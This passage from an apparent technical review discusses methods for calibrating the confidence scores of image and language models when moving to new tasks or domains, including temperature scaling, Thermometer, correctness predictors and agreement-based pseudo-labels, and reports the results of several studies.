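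Another approach is to estimate the target accuracy and adjust the confidence to match. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence cutoff so that the share of source answers above it equals the source accuracy, then use the share of target answers above the same cutoff as their estimate of target accuracy. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but Garg and colleagues stress that the method must fail on some shifts. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* uses an estimate of target accuracy to calibrate directly, and reports that existing methods often fail when the domains are very different.

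*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) needs no source data. It creates a labeled set from unlabeled target images by blending pairs that the model assigns to different classes, with 65% of one image and 35% of the other. Each blend's pseudo-label is the class the model predicted for the dominant image. *PseudoCal* then runs the model on the blends, counts predictions that match the pseudo-labels as correct, and fits a temperature in the usual way.

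Without blending, the model's predictions would be checked against themselves, so it would appear to be 100% accurate and the fit would push every score toward 1. Blending changes the predicted class of some images, and Hu and colleagues argue that these tend to be images near the boundary between two classes, where real errors are also most common. On a task with photographs as the source and sketches as the target, the model was 34% accurate. Its ECE was 0.347 before calibration, 0.657 after fitting to its own predictions, 0.084 with PseudoCal and 0.044 with true target labels.

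This result depends on the blends producing about the right number of errors. Mixing ratios between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best. A ratio closer to 0.5 produces more errors and one closer to 1 produces fewer, but the method doesn't set the ratio based on the model's real accuracy. In one task where the model was 68% accurate, its predictions for a blend and for the blend's dominant image were both right or both wrong 62% of the time. Unrelated predictions with the same accuracy would match this way about 56% of the time. The method therefore seems to reproduce the overall pattern of confidence and accuracy without identifying which images the model gets wrong.

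By 2026, Dong and colleagues had compared several methods on a small network, LeNet-5, and found that large shifts could still leave high calibration error. With MNIST as the target, PseudoCal reduced ECE from 0.273 to 0.091. With SVHN as the target, a much larger shift, PseudoCal reduced ECE only from 0.619 to 0.524, and TransCal, an importance-weighting method, raised it to 0.637. Dong and colleagues' own method, which retrains the classifier, reached 0.215, compared with 0.010 for a method that used target labels.

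It is also unclear how to use PseudoCal with text, since the average of two questions is not a question. The nearest equivalent would blend a model's internal representations, and Hu and colleagues tried a version of this on images. It gave a higher ECE than no calibration in all nine tasks. (Pseudo-labels based on agreement between repeated answers need no blending.)

### Transfers between text tasks

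Afrin and Shihab tested several of these methods on language models in September 2026. Thirteen language model judges each read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then gave a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how correct the answer was. The eight domains were GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA, HumanEval, two sets of yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and summaries of conversations (SAMSum). Programs assigned most of the correctness labels by matching answers or running unit tests.

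The 1,176 transfers use 56 ordered pairs of different domains. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters account for 448 primary transfers, four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters for another 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 56. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers in these 728 transfers. The remaining 448 repeat the primary transfers with answers by Llama-3.2-1B.

Each domain had 40 questions. The calibrator was fitted on 24 labels from the source domain and tested on 24 answers from the target domain. The methods in the last two rows also used labels for the target's other 16 answers. The table gives the average change in Brier score from the raw scores (negative is an improvement) and the harm rate, which is the share of transfers in which the method made the Brier score worse.

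| Method | Brier change, primary | Harm rate, primary | Brier change, repeat | Harm rate, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Isotonic regression, source labels | −0.078 | 0.33 | −0.113 | 0.22 |
| One temperature from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
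| Platt scaling, importance-weighted | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.067 | 0.23 |
| Platt scaling, EM correction for label shift | +0.023 | 0.49 | +0.043 | 0.59 |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |

Importance weighting changed almost nothing. The EM correction was the only method with a worse average than the raw scores. The 95% interval for its primary result ran from −0.050 to +0.088, so it is uncertain whether the correction is worse than the raw scores, but it clearly undid most of the improvement from the Platt scaling it was applied to. With 16 target labels, temperature scaling had the lowest harm rate in both sets.

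Afrin and Shihab emphasize the contrast between the harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on target labels and 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on source labels. This comparison changes both the calibrator and the domain the labels come from. Switching to target labels reduces the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling, where the intervals overlap almost completely. Much of the advantage therefore comes from using temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling.

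This is probably because a temperature carries over less from the source. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would get 0.25, an improvement of 0.164. A high temperature moves every score toward 0.5 and so captures most of that improvement in any domain. Platt scaling can move the scores toward the source accuracy, which may be far from the target accuracy. In a fifth of the source fits, its slope was below 0.01, so it gave nearly every answer the same confidence. Even the best method in the table had a Brier score of 0.243, barely better than a constant confidence of 0.5.

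This crude improvement is smaller for better judges. The four larger judges had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling with source labels raised it by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. The changes went in the same direction for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232. Source labels raised its score by 0.052, while target labels lowered it by 0.052 and never did harm. The Sonnet results come from only one judge on eight domains, which is a small sample.

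### Why the weights did nothing

An importance-weighting method can fail because the domains do not overlap, covariate shift is the wrong assumption, or the code has a mistake. To tell these causes apart, Afrin and Shihab created artificial shifts from the judges' real scores. In their positive control, weighting has to help if it works at all. They set the true accuracy to 75% for scores below the median and 25% for scores above it, a pattern that Platt scaling with a non-negative slope cannot fit. They filled the source mostly with high scores and the target mostly with low ones. The table shows the average Brier score on the target.

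| Artificial shift | Platt scaling | With estimated correction | With true correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Accuracy at each score reversed | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

(The correction in the label-shift row is for the base rate. The other rows use importance weights.)

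The estimated weights worked as well as the true ones in the positive control, so the code is probably sound. In the second row there was little to correct, because the shift depended only on the score and Platt scaling already fitted the curve reasonably well. The EM correction recovered about a third of the possible improvement when the label shift assumption held exactly, and no correction could help in the last row.

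On the real transfers, the classifier that estimated the weights separated source questions from target questions with a median AUROC of 1.0. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the texts barely overlapped, at least when represented by counts of words and word pairs. The weights were almost identical, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. Here, this means that no source question looked more like the target than any other, though a developer might mistake the high number for a good sign.

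The conclusion is plausible, since grade-school word problems have little in common with programming tasks, but the AUROC is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The classifier was trained on only 24 source questions and 16 target questions, and without cross-fitting it was probably evaluated on the same questions. With so few texts and so many distinct words, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups, including random halves of one benchmark. The positive control does not rule this out, because it used 200 source answers and a shift in a single number. It tested the arithmetic of weighting but not the estimation of weights from a few dozen texts.

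The two domains might overlap more under another representation of the text, and Afrin and Shihab make no claim about other representations. Embeddings or broad features such as length and topic would be worth trying. But a coarser representation makes the covariate-shift assumption harder to satisfy, because answers with similar representations must have the same chance of being right in both domains. At the extreme, the representation is just the confidence score. Overlap is then easy to achieve, but the assumption becomes that each score has the same accuracy in both domains, and if that were true, a flexible calibrator would transfer without weights. A useful representation has to capture whatever makes the accuracy at a given score differ between domains and leave out features that only identify the domain.

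### What an accuracy gap can show

Developers sometimes use the difference in accuracy between source and target as a sign of whether a calibrator will transfer. Afrin and Shihab show that the gap does provide a lower limit on the error:

target calibration error ≥ accuracy gap − change in mean calibrated score − gap between mean score and accuracy on the source

In the earlier label-shift example, accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but the uncorrected mean score falls only from 0.80 to 0.74. The calibration error on the target domain is therefore at least 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

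A small gap does not guarantee a small calibration error on the target. Suppose that in a source domain and two target domains, half of the scores are 1/4 and half are 3/4. The scores are calibrated on the source and the first target. In the second target, answers with a score of 1/4 are right three quarters of the time, and answers with a score of 3/4 are right one quarter of the time. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains, so the gap is zero for both targets, but the calibration error is zero for the first target and 1/2 for the second.

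In the primary transfers, the correlation between the gap and the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second answer generator, it was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab measured the gap and the change in Brier score on separate answers. Using the same labels for both would have raised the first correlation from 0.25 to 0.44, which could have made the gap look like a useful predictor. With both generators, the raw Brier score on the 16 labeled target answers predicted the calibrated Brier score better than the gap did.

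They also turned the inequality into a certificate that rejects a calibrator if its target error must exceed some tolerance. To allow for sampling noise, it subtracts four margins for the source and two for the target from the estimated limit. With n labels in a domain, K candidate calibrators and a failure probability δ, each margin is

√( ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n )

For six candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.44 with 16 labels. The certificate then subtracts about 2.7 in total, but an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, so the certificate can never reject a calibrator. Reducing each margin to 0.05 takes 1,266 labels per domain, and the total subtracted is still 0.30. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain and a tolerance of 0.10, the certificate detected only 13% of the calibrators that exceeded the tolerance. Its guarantee is valid, but anyone with a thousand target labels could fit a new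 calibrator instead. The certificate can only reject calibrators, so one that passes may still be badly calibrated.

### How far the results reach

Each transfer has only 24 test answers, so chance alone can decide whether a calibrator seems to help or harm, and only the averages mean much. The intervals are wide because the 448 primary transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and target domain. The ranking was stable across ten different divisions of the questions. Temperature scaling with target labels was always best or tied for best, and its harm rate never exceeded 0.16.

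The answers came from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may make different mistakes than a current model. Some judges also failed to follow the format. One gave no readable number for 21% of the answers, and Afrin and Shihab scored these answers 0.5. Leaving them out changed the results very little.

The labels are doubtful in two domains, SAMSum and TruthfulQA. In SAMSum, a small language model decided 65% of the labels because the word overlap with the reference was inconclusive. Using a fixed overlap cutoff instead would have changed about two thirds of the domain's labels. TruthfulQA had a similar but smaller problem. The weak correlation with the accuracy gap was about the same without these domains (0.29), but Afrin and Shihab do not report the harm rates separately.

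The result for 16 target labels therefore applies most directly to small judges with very poor raw scores. For a model that is usually right, 16 random labels would often be too few, because they might contain no errors.

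## Calibrators learned from other tasks

A developer who has calibrated the same model on many tasks knows roughly which temperatures to expect on a new one. With 16 labels from the new task, the developer can adjust that expectation instead of relying on either source alone.

Suppose the best temperatures on past tasks averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a few labels on the new task suggest 3.0 with a standard error of 1.0. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

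(2.0/0.5² + 3.0/1.0²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1.0²) = (8 + 3) / (4 + 1) = 2.2

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate toward the average of similar cases. The past temperatures act as a prior, which has less influence as labels accumulate. With four times as many labels and the same estimate of 3.0, the standard error would be 0.5 and the combined temperature 2.5. With no labels, the combined temperature is the prior's average, 2.0.

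If ten labels give a temperature estimate with a standard error of 1.0, forty labels reduce the error to 0.5. The temperatures from past tasks also have a spread of 0.5, so a prior based on them is as informative as forty labels. A prediction based on the new task's unlabeled questions could be more informative. If such predictions were typically off by 0.25, they would be as informative as 160 labels.

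The formula does not check whether the new task resembles the old ones. If the estimate from the labels had been a temperature of 6.0, the formula would still have returned 2.8. For a task like the old ones, the typical gap between the prior mean and the label estimate would be about √(0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.12. A gap of 4.0 is more than three times that, which is a reason to distrust the prior and label more answers.

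### Predicting a temperature from unlabeled questions

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a network to make such predictions. A language model converts each question into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, just before it computes the logits. Thermometer is a small network that takes this list and returns a positive number. Training works as follows:

1. Pick one of the labeled tasks and draw a batch of its questions.
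2. Run the network on each question and average the outputs. The average is the task's temperature.
3. Divide the language model's logits by that temperature and compute the log loss on the correct answers, plus a mild penalty that favors temperatures near 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss, then repeat with another task.

Only the third step uses labels. For a new task, the developer runs the finished network on unlabeled questions and averages the outputs. Shen and colleagues prove that the noise in this average shrinks about as fast as one over the square root of the number of questions. Averaging over more questions does not help if the network's predictions are wrong for the task as a whole.

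They tested it on Llama-2-Chat 7B. For MMLU, they held out each of the 57 subjects in turn, training on the other 56 and testing on the one held out. For MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets with written answers, they trained on six datasets and tested on six others. On MRQA, the model judged its own answers "Yes" or "No", and the labels came from a text-similarity measure such as ROUGE-L, so they carry that measure's biases. The table gives average ECE.

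| Method | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| One temperature fitted to the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted to the test task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

On MMLU, a single pooled temperature achieves 71% of the improvement that the test task's own labels would bring. Thermometer closes 72% of the remaining gap and reduces ECE in all 57 subjects. On MRQA, it closes only 14% of the corresponding gap, and the intervals overlap. On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection, Thermometer's results for Llama were within noise of the pooled temperature's, but it did better with FLAN-T5-XL on 20 of the 23.

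MMLU favors calibrators learned from other tasks because its subjects all use four-option exam questions and 56 of them were available for training. Performance rose sharply between five and ten training tasks and more slowly after that. Even on MMLU, ordinary temperature scaling matched the learned calibrator with about 30 labels from the new subject.

### A correction curve from twenty questions

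Calibration errors in different subjects can cancel out in a benchmark's average, so Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) wanted a correction for the narrow topic a user was asking about. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to take 20 unlabeled questions from a topic and predict how accurate a larger model would be on that topic at different levels of confidence.

The output is a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers scoring above each of ten cutoffs. Subtracting the number of correct answers above one cutoff from the number above a lower one gives the number correct between them, and so the accuracy in that range. Suppose 100 answers score above 0.8 with a precision of 0.85, and 60 of them score above 0.9 with a precision of 0.95. Then 85 of the 100 are right, including 57 of the 60. The other 28 correct answers are among the 40 that score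 between 0.8 and 0.9, so the calibrated score there is 0.70.

To get enough training examples, Li and colleagues built 20,000 artificial topics by mixing a benchmark's subjects in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They computed each mixture's true curve from its labels and trained the recalibrator to reproduce the curve from 20 of its questions. Training penalized overestimating precision five times as heavily as underestimating it. Besides MMLU, they used XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another that covers ten genres in 15 languages. The table gives average ECE on new mixtures.

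| Method | PaLM2-Large, XNLI | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all topics | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature from 20 labeled questions | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Recalibrator, 20 unlabeled questions | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| True curve of the topic | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The recalibrator was the best practical method in every column, but most of the error remained. The method in the third row is a weak baseline because Li and colleagues chose its temperature by minimizing ECE on the 20 questions, and ECE on so few answers is mostly sampling noise.

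Li and colleagues also used the curves to choose cutoffs. With a target precision of 90% for PaLM2-Large on MMLU, the recalibrator's cutoffs met the target on 85% of the mixtures, compared with 64% for a single curve averaged over all topics. Much of this advantage seems to come from the lopsided penalty, because the success rate fell to 68% when they trained with a symmetric one. Recognizing the topic may therefore add little to a curve that is conservative on every topic.

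The MMLU test used new mixtures of subjects already seen in training. Only the XNLI test included unseen material: 10 of the 150 combinations of genre and language were held out from training. The recalibrator met the 90% target on 74% of mixtures of these combinations, against 63% for the single curve. This is a mild test, since every genre still appeared in training in at least five languages.

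### Later universal calibrators

Both methods were developed when Llama 2 and PaLM 2 were current, and later work has more often bypassed Thermometer than tested it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) leaves many methods that need additional training out of its comparisons. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) rejects Thermometer as a baseline because it depends on one model's hidden states and is ambiguous for labels that span several tokens. Because it needs hidden states, Thermometer also can't be used with models available only through an API.

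Their own calibrator, CalibFormer, instead uses the few solved examples that developers often put in a prompt, where a language model's predictions can be compared with known answers. CalibFormer is a network with 0.61 million parameters. For each example in turn, it receives the model's top two probabilities and three measures of how well the model did on the previous example. It then estimates the chance that the model's answer to the new question is right. In effect, it learns from other tasks how far to trust a handful of labels, as the shrinkage formula does with a temperature.

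Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten classification tasks, then tested it on four other models and up to eight other tasks. With randomly chosen examples, it reduced average ECE from between 0.102 and 0.257 to between 0.045 and 0.072, depending on the model. The better of two ways of fitting a temperature to the same examples gave 0.067 to 0.091. CalibFormer sometimes slightly worsened the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated. Qwen3.5-9B's ECE on one set of product reviews rose from 0.043 to 0.063 when the examples resembled the question.

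In one of their ablations, adding a numerical representation of each input's text raised average ECE on unseen tasks from 0.054 to 0.085. They attribute this to memorization of the training domains. Thermometer relies entirely on a representation of the question, so ten training tasks may be too few for that approach, even if 56 similar ones were enough.

### Predictors that read the answers

Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict correctness from the question and answer, instead of adjusting a score. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such predictor could work for many language models.

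The general predictor is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the combined graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A judge with access to the reference answers did the grading. The predictor's input includes the name of the model that gave the answer. For comparison, each model also has a specific predictor, trained on about 10,000 of its own graded answers. In the last row of the table, the specific predictor was trained on TriviaQA and the general one only on MMLU.

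| Answers to be judged | ECE, specific | ECE, general | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU (unseen model) | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU (unseen model) | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| TriviaQA (unseen dataset) | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.896 |

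The general predictor ranked answers at least as well as the specific one in every row, but it was trained on about eight times as many graded answers. Performance barely dropped on a new model. On a new dataset, the predictor kept its ranking quality but not its calibration. Refitting its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 labels, reduced ECE from 0.105 to 0.031.

Predictors may transfer between models partly because they use knowledge of the right answers, and whether an answer is right doesn't depend on which model gave it. In support of this, Xiao and colleagues found that giving the predictor the chosen option as well as the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the specific one's by 4. They also found that models had no special advantage in predicting their own mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than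 Llama3-70B did.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, repeated the exercise with much newer models. They trained on 32,419 graded answers to 20 benchmarks from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions, AUROC was 0.862 for those seven models and averaged 0.814 for thirteen others, among them GPT-6 Astra. Training on the four strongest models alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding answers from three weaker models raised the mean to 0.814, probably in part because strong models make too few mistakes to learn from.

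Calibration again transferred less well than ranking. For four unseen open-weight models, ECE was 0.259. Platt scaling with 100 labels reduced it to 0.076, and isotonic regression with the same number reduced it to 0.058. When Hayes and colleagues held out whole domains, ECE was 0.271, and about 100 labels from the new domain reduced it to 0.050. The labels did not restore the AUROC lost on unfamiliar domains.

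### From mathematics to factual questions

Training a language model can also produce labels from another task as a by-product. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model repeatedly answers mathematical problems, and a program marks each answer to provide the reward. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) reuses these marks in a method called CoCal, which trains a small companion network to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, without changing the model.

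Ni and colleagues compared the companion with an identical network trained afterward on fresh answers from the finished model, with the same number of answers per question. On five mathematics benchmarks, the companion for Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 0.096, against 0.120 for the later network. They then applied both to five sets of factual questions without refitting, using a version whose targets also reflect how often the model solves each problem. Average ECE was 0.104 for the companion and 0.176 for the later network.

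They suggest that the companion benefits from exposure to the model at many levels of ability, including early stages when it makes more mistakes. This is plausible, but the advantage varies by dataset. On three of the factual datasets, the companion's average ECE was 0.071 and the later network's was 0.178. On the other two, where the model was right only 11% and 22% of the time, the figures were about 0.154 and 0.173.

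Giving every answer a confidence of 0.31, the model's average accuracy over the five datasets, would have produced an average ECE of 0.118. The companion did slightly better without any factual labels, whereas choosing that constant requires them. Its scores also carry some information about individual answers. The version trained on plain right-or-wrong labels had an AUROC of 0.726 on the factual questions, compared with 0.667 for the best version of the later network.

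Ni and colleagues also moved the companion between policies, meaning versions of the model with different training. Between stages of the same training run, ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. They then tried policies from two other training methods that teach the model to state its confidence. The companion improved on the stated confidence at all three stages of one method, but its advantage became inconsistent at later stages of the other. That second method adds a passage of reasoning about confidence after each answer, which probably changes the hidden states the companion depends on. All these policies came from the same original model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the companion would transfer to a different model family.

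### Does the new task resemble the old ones?

The impossibility result for unlabeled data applies to these methods too. They avoid it by assuming that the relationship between inputs and miscalibration is the same on the new task as on the training tasks.

A developer can test this by leaving some past tasks out of training, but the result depends on which ones. When Hayes and colleagues excluded five benchmarks at a time, AUROC was 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. One of these tests excluded two sets of visual mathematics problems but kept a third in the training data. The predictor performed much worse when whole domains were excluded. A company about to use a calibrator on legal questions for the first time should therefore test it by leaving out entire fields, not single benchmarks.

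Comparing a new task's inputs with the training inputs can reveal that the task is unfamiliar, but a model can make different errors even on similar inputs. Dhar and colleagues instead compare patterns of miscalibration. They describe each pairing of model and task by its average confidence and accuracy at each position in the prompt, then plot the pairings on a two-dimensional map to see whether new ones fall among those used for training. This comparison is more relevant to calibration because tasks with entirely different wording can produce the same overconfidence. However, measuring accuracy requires labels from the new task, and such maps distort distances, so a pairing that appears close to the training pairings may not be.

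The most direct check is to label a small random sample. With 50 labels and an accuracy near 0.7, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 0.065. If average confidence is 0.27 too high, the gap is about four standard errors and easy to detect. A gap of 0.05 would go unnoticed.

Without such a check, a calibrator can fail badly on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe to tell when a video model has seen enough to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.104 and 0.144 on familiar data and 0.808 on an outside benchmark. Its decisions on that benchmark were right 14% of the time with the old cutoff and 87% of the time with a cutoff chosen on the benchmark itself, so the probe still separated sufficient from insufficient video well. Temperature scaling could not have repaired the decisions, and a label-shift correction would have started from the share of positive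 predictions at the same unreliable cutoff.

A prior from only one task is especially risky. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that temperatures fitted on one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B gave an average ECE 0.089 higher when used on other datasets. By contrast, the temperature that Afrin and Shihab pooled over seven domains did almost as well as one fitted to 16 target labels.

### Labels spent and labels saved

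Training Thermometer on nearly all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions saves about 30 labels on a new subject, so it would take some 470 new tasks to save as many labels as the training used. But the MMLU labels are free to download, while labelling 30 of a company's own questions may take an expert an afternoon. Training on the free labels is worthwhile if they come from tasks similar enough to the company's.

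Training on other tasks is more worthwhile for a predictor that would otherwise need thousands of labels. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs on about 80,000 graded answers, and a new dataset then needed roughly 700 labels instead of 10,000. At that rate, the labels saved exceed the graded answers used in training after nine datasets. But the eight models had answered the same questions, so the 80,000 grades required only about 10,000 reference answers, and the savings exceed that number by the second dataset. CoCal's labels require no additional sampling, while the comparison network needed 14 hours of it on one GPU, but only a developer who is training the model can collect CoCal's labels.

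These savings are relative to training the same predictor from scratch. A developer who needs only a low ECE can use far fewer labels by applying Platt scaling to the confidence that models state about their own answers. In Hayes and colleagues' main test, this method gave an ECE of 0.034 when fitted on about 1,000 labels, while their predictor, trained on 32,419 graded answers, had an ECE of 0.107 without refitting. The predictor was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.863 instead of 0.610 and a Brier score of 0.164 instead of 0.232.

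## Agreement and self-evaluation as substitute labels

A calibrator borrowed from other tasks still depends on correctness labels from somewhere. A developer with none can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers match. The case for letting agreement stand in for correctness has three steps:

1. A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so a model's samples agree more often when it is right.
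2. Among the answers that a model gives in a share s of its samples, a share s is right.
3. A calibrator fitted to predict agreement therefore also predicts correctness.

The first step is plausible, but it concerns only the order of the answers. The second step concerns the scale and doesn't follow from the first. It amounts to assuming that the model's distribution over answers is already calibrated.

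Suppose that answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time and answers with 50% agreement are right 40% of the time. Higher agreement still means higher accuracy, but a calibrator fitted to agreement outputs 0.9 for the first group because it estimates P(agreement | score) instead of P(correct | score). Fitting it on more questions makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 0.2 error.

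Agreement can also underestimate accuracy. If a model answers each question correctly in 70% of its samples and never repeats a wrong answer, two of its answers to the same question match with probability 0.7² = 0.49. Average agreement is then 21 percentage points below accuracy.

Repeated mistakes are the more serious problem. If the model gives the same wrong date in every sample, every comparison counts as agreement, and nothing in the data distinguishes this from giving the right date every time.

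### Votes, rates and verdicts

Suppose a model answers one question ten times, giving 12 six times, 14 three times and 15 once. The right answer is 14. The developer also asks the model whether each answer is correct.

| Answer | Majority-vote label | Agreement rate | P(True) | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

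A majority-vote label is a hard pseudo-label that discards the vote margin, so an answer that wins six to four gets the same label of 1 as one that wins unanimously. If the developer also uses the majority answer as the model's final answer, every label is 1 and fitting the calibrator pushes all the scores toward 1. Label errors also concentrate on answers the model strongly favors, so a correction that assumes constant error rates won't remove them.

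The agreement rate is a soft label that preserves how strongly the samples agree, but estimating it accurately for each question takes many samples. P(True) takes only one short query per answer, and it can in principle expose a mistake that the model makes every time. However, models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown, and the same error that produces a wrong answer can also give that answer a high P(True).

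### One extra answer per question

A calibrator can be fitted without an accurate agreement rate for each question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use just two answers per question, the one to be calibrated and a second used only to check whether the two match.

Let S be the unknown chance that a new sample matches the first answer. Let B be 1 if the second answer does match and 0 otherwise, and let U be any score computed from the question and the first answer. For a given question and first answer, the average of B is S. Averaging over all the answers with the same score gives

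E[B | U] = E[S | U]

Each B is therefore a very noisy but unbiased observation of S, and pooling many questions averages out the noise. Suppose half the answers at some score have S = 1 and half have S = 0.5, so average agreement is 0.75. With 200 questions and two responses to each, the standard error of the estimate is 0.031. Drawing 100 extra responses per question instead of one reduces it to 0.018 but requires 20,200 responses in total. Spreading the same 20,200 responses over 10,100 questions, two per question, reduces it to 0.004.

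The method has two stages. The first supplies a score, either the existing token probability or the output of a logistic regression that predicts agreement from the model's internal state at its last token. The second fits an isotonic regression from that score to agreement, using questions that the first stage did not use. After fitting, the model answers each new question only once.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error with respect to agreement shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) √(ln n), whatever the distribution of the data. This is slow. For 400 questions the expression is 0.90, before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at that size. It also says nothing about correctness. If C is the reported confidence and y the correctness label,

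|P(y = 1 | C) − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[y − S | C]|

The theorem controls only the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between accuracy and agreement, which cannot be estimated from unlabeled data.

### Thirty-six combinations of model and dataset

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered questions from GSM8K and PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, and six also answered factual questions from SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, 400 of them for calibration. The table gives averages over the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

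| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Token probability, final answer | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 | 0.147 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.401 |
| Binary agreement, token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
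| Binary agreement, learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Agreement with 100 samples per test question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| Same two stages, correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 | 0.038 | 0.064 |

The method cut the ECE of token probabilities by almost two-thirds without labels. With 800 responses in total, the learned score had a lower ECE than regressions trained on agreement rates estimated from ten times as many responses.

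The Brier scores are less impressive. The accuracies Zollo and colleagues report imply that a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy on each dataset would average 0.170. Calibrated token probabilities score 0.167, which is only slightly better. The method mostly recovers the average accuracy, but it is still an achievement to do that without labels, which the constant requires.

Both versions have a lower ECE than the 100-sample agreement rate they are meant to predict, because a less informative score lets errors cancel. Suppose half the answers have an agreement rate of 1.0 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have a rate of 0.4 and are right 60% of the time. The agreement rate has an ECE of 0.20. A score that does not distinguish the two groups is 0.70 for every answer, which equals their overall accuracy, so its ECE is zero.

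The second step of the argument holds much better for mathematics than for factual questions. For the five Qwen3 models, the root-mean-square calibration error of the 100-sample agreement rate was 0.037 on GSM8K but 0.204 on WebQuestions. Some of this gap may come from the grader, which accepted a response only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. It would therefore reject correct answers missing from the references.

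The relation between a score and agreement can also change between datasets. When Zollo and colleagues moved calibrators between GSM8K and PolyMath, the calibrator based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the raw probabilities at 0.101. The learned score was slightly better than both, at 0.095.

### Training a model on its own agreement

The binary-agreement method leaves the model unchanged. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, instead train the model so that its P(True) matches its agreement rate. Their target weights each vote by the model's own verdict:

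target for an answer = sum of P(True) over samples with that answer ÷ sum of P(True) over all samples

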